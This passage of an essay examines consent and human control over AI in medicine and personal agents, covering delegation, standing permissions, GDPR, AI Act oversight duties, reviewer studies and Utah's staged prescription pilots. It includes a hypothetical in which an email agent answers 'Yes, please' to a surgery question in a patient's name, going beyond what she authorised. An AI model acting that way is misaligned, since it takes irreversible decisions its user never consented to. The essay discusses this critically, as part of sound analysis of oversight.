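"Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems" proposes two necessary conditions for such control. Under the tracking condition, the system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. Under the tracing condition, every outcome must be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system. Later discussions stress that this person must have a proper technical and moral understanding of the system, so formally naming someone as responsible would not be enough.

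The woman's program would fail the tracking condition if it ignored a fact that her surgeons consider important, such as her work as a violinist. It would fail the tracing condition if the developers assumed that surgeons would check its recommendations, the surgeons assumed that the developers had tested them, and nobody understood how the program weighed a spread against lasting harm.

Both conditions could hold, however, while the woman had no control. Suppose her surgeons think a spread is three times as bad as the lasting harm, the developers build in that ratio, and everyone involved understands and stands behind it. The program then tracks the reasons of the people who designed and deployed it, and its recommendations trace back to responsible people, but she is not one of them. If she thinks a spread is only one and a half times as bad, the program gives her the wrong advice even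 though it is under human control.

The account has this gap because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven were mainly concerned that somebody should be answerable for harm. They built it on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In one of Fischer and Ravizza's examples, a learner turns a car to the right while her instructor, who has his own controls, sits ready to turn it right himself if she tries to go left. The learner guides the car and is responsible for the turn, even though the car would have gone right whatever she did. Guiding the car in this way may be enough for responsibility, but it isn't enough for consent. A patient whose surgeon would have operated anyway has not given meaningful permission, however willingly she agreed. For the woman to have control, the arrangement has to respond to her reasons as well as the hospital's, and her answer has to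 affect what happens.

### Asking for care without AI

Some patients may want to refuse the use of an AI program while still accepting treatment. In *The right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning by artificial intelligence* (2020), Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm defended a right to do this on three grounds: the doctor's role in helping patients form and act on their own preferences, the bias and opacity of AI systems, and reasonable worries about the systems' future effects on health care and society. None of these grounds requires the patient to show that her doctor would be more accurate than the program.

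The right would cost many clinics little to honour now, but it could become expensive. If a hospital builds AI into every scanner, as in Holm's example, offering care without it means keeping old machines and staff who can still use them. That care may also be worse. A hospital could reasonably object that it has no duty to offer a less accurate scan to someone who dislikes software, much as it has no duty to offer surgery with obsolete instruments.

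The objection is weaker when the program makes recommendations. The woman can accept a scanner that uses AI, as long as a doctor will go through watching and removal with her without starting from the program's answer. Almost any hospital that employs surgeons could offer such a discussion, and it would protect the part of the decision that depends on her values. A right to a human judgment on request therefore seems easier to defend than a right to a hospital without software.

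### Handing the decision over

Other patients would prefer not to hear the percentages, or would like somebody else to decide. These are separate requests, because a patient can decline to hear about risks and still choose between the options, or hear every detail and then ask her surgeon to choose.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument for allowing both. Informed consent is a patient's right, not her duty. If its purpose is to serve her autonomy, she should be able to waive it autonomously. We already accept something similar with advance directives, which bind doctors after a patient has lost the capacity to decide.

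Bioethicists have nonetheless usually disapproved of letting a patient give her doctor blanket permission to do whatever he thinks appropriate. One reason is that consent covers an act only under the description she agreed to, and "whatever you think best" barely describes the act. She might agree expecting a tablet and then have an organ removed. Another reason is that people can't waive every right. The encyclopedia suggests that the right to leave a clinical trial may be one they can't waive.

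What the encyclopedia calls a "waiveable waiver" falls between these positions. The patient asks her doctor to spare her the details or decide for her until she says otherwise. She stops using the right for now but still holds it. This seems the best of the three positions for most care, because it respects her wish not to decide and lets her change her mind.

Its protection ends when the decision takes effect, though. If the woman chooses watching and leaves the yearly judgments to her doctors, she can take the decision back at any scan for ten years. If she leaves the choice between watching and removal to them and they choose removal, she can take it back only until the surgeon cuts. Someone who has delegated a decision may also have no prompt to reconsider it unless the delegate reports to her. Her doctor should therefore tell her what he has decided before he acts on it, even if she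 asked him not to explain why.

Automated advice can make it unclear who receives a decision that a patient delegates. Suppose a patient tells her surgeon, "You decide," and he adopts a program's recommendation without examining it. She chose him because he knows her and can answer for the result. The common law has long held that an agent usually may not pass on a delegated task without permission from the person who assigned it, and the same principle is sensible here. The surgeon may treat the recommendation as evidence, but if he intends only to follow it, she should know that before she hands over the decision.

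### Agents with a standing permission

Software now acts on delegated authority outside medicine. In September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents that work around the clock on their own cloud computers and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* describes the company's example of a tester who had forgotten to bill a publication for an article. The Dot found the missed bill, prepared an invoice and sent it once the tester approved. Dots have built-in rules about when to act alone and when to ask the user, and users can add their own. When a Dot does research in the background without instructions, it can read from connected apps but cannot send messages or change anything.

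Users control what a Dot may do through ChatGPT's existing app permissions. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, a user can approve one action, approve it together with future low-risk actions on the same account, or, for some personal accounts, always allow supported actions without being asked again. The last option isn't available for actions that need additional safety review, and a saved approval doesn't override OpenAI's other protections.

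OpenAI has since tried to make Dots interrupt people less. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026) quotes the company's 2 December announcement that a Dot is now "less likely to ask for permission you've already given", while still checking before important actions. But it is hard to tell what a user has already permitted. Someone who let her Dot send one invoice may have meant to allow only that invoice, all invoices to that client, or anything to do with billing.

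A standing permission, like any consent, is limited by its description. It covers an action if the user would recognise the action as the sort of thing she had in mind when she gave permission. The agent should ask again when the action is of a new kind, when a mistake would be much more serious or hard to undo, or when something has changed that she would want to consider.

Suppose the woman has told her agent to answer routine emails from the hospital, such as requests to confirm the time of a scan. Then the hospital writes, "Do you wish to go ahead with removal?", and the agent, which has seen the recommendation in her records, replies, "Yes, please." Her instruction allowed the agent to send the email, but she never consented to the operation. The surgeon might innocently mistake the reply for her own, but once agents that write in people's names are common, a hospital can no longer reasonably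 treat an email as the patient's own answer. English law is already strict about people who decide for others. A person can appoint an attorney to make health decisions for her, but the attorney must be an adult human being and can act only once she lacks capacity or the attorney reasonably believes that she does.

Automated purchasing is gradually moving towards standing permission. OpenAI added a payment feature, ChatGPT Wallet, in November 2026. According to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026), users must approve each purchase with a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan. Financial Express' *What is ChatGPT Wallet* reports that the company plans to let users set spending limits and approve certain purchases in advance, so that a Dot can complete them more autonomously.

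A fingerprint proves that the user approved a purchase, but not that she read what she was buying. If an agent asks for approval 20 times a day and one request in a thousand is a mistake, she will meet a mistake about once every fifty days, and by then approving has become a habit. Fewer requests could therefore give her more control, if the agent keeps asking about the right things. A spending limit caps what she can lose but doesn't describe what she wants. "Running shoes in my size for under $120" is a fairly definite permission, whereas "Anything good for my health for under $500" would let the agent buy a supplement that she would never have chosen.

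The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained* notes that users can step in at any time, but also that such agents work best with broad access to people's data and accounts. Stepping in is useful only before the agent has finished acting. The man who moved his savings could let an agent sell up to £500 of shares a month and require it to ask before any larger sale. Or it could tell him about each larger sale a day in advance, so that he could cancel. If it told him only afterwards, he might be able to buy the shares back, but perhaps at a higher price.

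### When the law treats advice as a decision

European data protection law distinguishes advice that a person considers from a decision that a machine makes. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. People can waive this protection by explicitly consenting, which is one of the exceptions to the right. Even then, they can demand human intervention, express their own view and contest the decision.

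An organisation could avoid these duties by having one company calculate a result and another sign off the decision. The SCHUFA ruling (Case C-634/21, December 2023) dealt with that arrangement. A lender refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. When she asked how SCHUFA had reached the score, it gave her only general information and argued that it merely supplied scores, while its customers made the decisions. The German court that referred the case found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

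To close a gap in protection, the Court of Justice counted the credit score as the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA would owe the loan applicant no explanation because it had not refused the loan, and the bank could not give her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The test is how the score affects what happens to people, so a human signature at the end does not by itself mean that a person made the decision.

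The court did not define "strongly", and counting agreements can't fully answer the question. A surgeon who follows a program in 95% of cases may be approving whatever appears on the screen, or he may examine each patient and find that the program is usually right. His behaviour in the other cases is more informative. If he departs from the program when a patient is a violinist, or when a scan is blurred, he is responding to reasons. If his few departures follow no pattern, or he never departs, the program is probably deciding. A hospital could also test this by having him record his own view of some cases before he sees the recommendation.

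Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties start on 2 December 2027 for the Act's listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for medical devices and other regulated products. They give powers to the surgeon and the hospital, so the patient benefits only if the surgeon uses those powers well.

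### Whether reviewers catch errors

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribed human oversight. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies do harm by making it easier for governments to adopt faulty tools and then blame the people overseeing them. Green proposed that agencies should first have to show that a tool is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight, and then submit their case to public review.

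Green was writing before chatbots were in wide use, but later experiments mostly support him. In 2025 Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues, working for the European Commission's research centre, reported an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. The professionals were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

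Training is the obvious remedy, and the AI Act relies on it, but trained people who are free to reject faulty advice can still be misled by it. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult a language model's recommendations on written cases and were free to ignore them. For some physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for half of the cases. These physicians averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received only sound recommendations. The study was small, with 44 physicians, and it can't show how much worse untrained physicians would have done.

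The 2026 studies support the same conclusion. The physicians whose model cited its sources and the analysts who worked with Anthropic's agent could all have rejected the advice they got, but the physicians relied on wrong answers and the analysts usually sided with the agent. The power to override advice is weak evidence of control if people rarely use it when they should.

The experiments count against treating human review as a guarantee that errors will be caught, but they don't show that it is useless. The physicians who used the citing model did better with it than without it, so a doctor and a program together may still serve patients better than the doctor alone. A hospital can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting a few known ones among real cases.

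### Staged review in Utah

Utah is testing an arrangement in which human review of a program decreases as the program is shown to be reliable. On 5 October 2026 the company Nolla Health began offering first-time acne prescriptions to adults in the state without a doctor's visit. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) explains that patients scan their faces with an app and enter their medical history. The software then scores the acne and picks from eight skin medicines. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the system must block or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

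The table follows the state office for the type of review and HealthDay for the numbers of patients.

| Stage | What physicians do | Who can stop a wrong prescription before the patient uses it |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians must approve each prescription before it goes to a pharmacy | Physicians, pharmacist, patient |
| Next 400 patients | Review every prescription weekly, after the program has issued it | Pharmacist, patient |
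| Later patients | Check at least 10% of prescriptions each month | Pharmacist, patient |

Accounts conflict on when physicians review the prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports daily reviews in the middle stage and a weekly sample afterwards. Either way, most patients in the last stage will receive a prescription that no physician reviews. If physicians check only the minimum, a wrong prescription has about a one in ten chance of being in the monthly sample.

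Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that Nolla can move to the next stage only if it agrees with the reviewing physicians at least 95% of the time and never misses a "hard stop", meaning a patient it should have passed to a physician. These benchmarks are sensible, but if the physicians see the program's choice before they make their own, some of that agreement may reflect deference. A perfect record on hard stops is also weaker evidence when there are few such patients. If only 20 people in a stage should have been stopped and the program stopped them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 14%.

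The state's separate pilots for renewing existing prescriptions raise similar questions. Legion Health must reach more than 98% agreement on its first 250 psychiatric refills and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic has published results from its first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic's system generally agreed with physicians, but the sample was small and the physicians were the company's own. The state has started an independent review.

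The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) acknowledges that 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the Doctronic pilot in April 2026. The state declined to suspend the pilot but later removed two drugs from it. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen objected in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review in such designs becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Nolla met with the board before its own pilot began, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

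The patient's formal powers are the same at every stage. She can decline the prescription, stop using the cream, message a physician in the app, or ask for a free consultation with one at any hour. Her own vigilance matters more after the first 100 patients, because a physician no longer has to approve the prescription before she uses it. Nolla's chief executive told the Los Angeles Times that no person writes the prescriptions, but each one carries a clinician's name, so a patient in the last stage could easily assume that the named doctor had considered her case. Telling her which stage she is in would correct that and let her decide whether to consult a physician before using the cream.

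Utah's agreements make a licensed physician the prescriber of record, preserve patients' right to sue, and require insurance that covers the AI, so a patient who is harmed has someone to hold responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition would be better satisfied if that physician also understood how the program makes its choices and where it tends to fail.

The power to withdraw is nevertheless worth a good deal with acne cream. The most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, which the patient will notice and can end by stopping the cream. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that patients also complete weekly check-ins, and that those who aren't improving go to a clinician. Whether patients who stop have an acceptable alternative is less certain. The app costs about $5 a month, and compounded medicines about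 $50 more, whereas a dermatologist typically charges $150 to $300 for a visit. The free consultation helps, because a patient who can't afford a dermatologist can still ask for a person.

She might not notice every mistake. If the rash is something other than acne, the cream may only delay the right treatment. For most patients that delay would be a nuisance. The state office says it is less willing to test a program where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. Staged review of this kind would suit the woman's program badly, because a surgeon might already have operated by the time a weekly review found that the program had overstated her risk.
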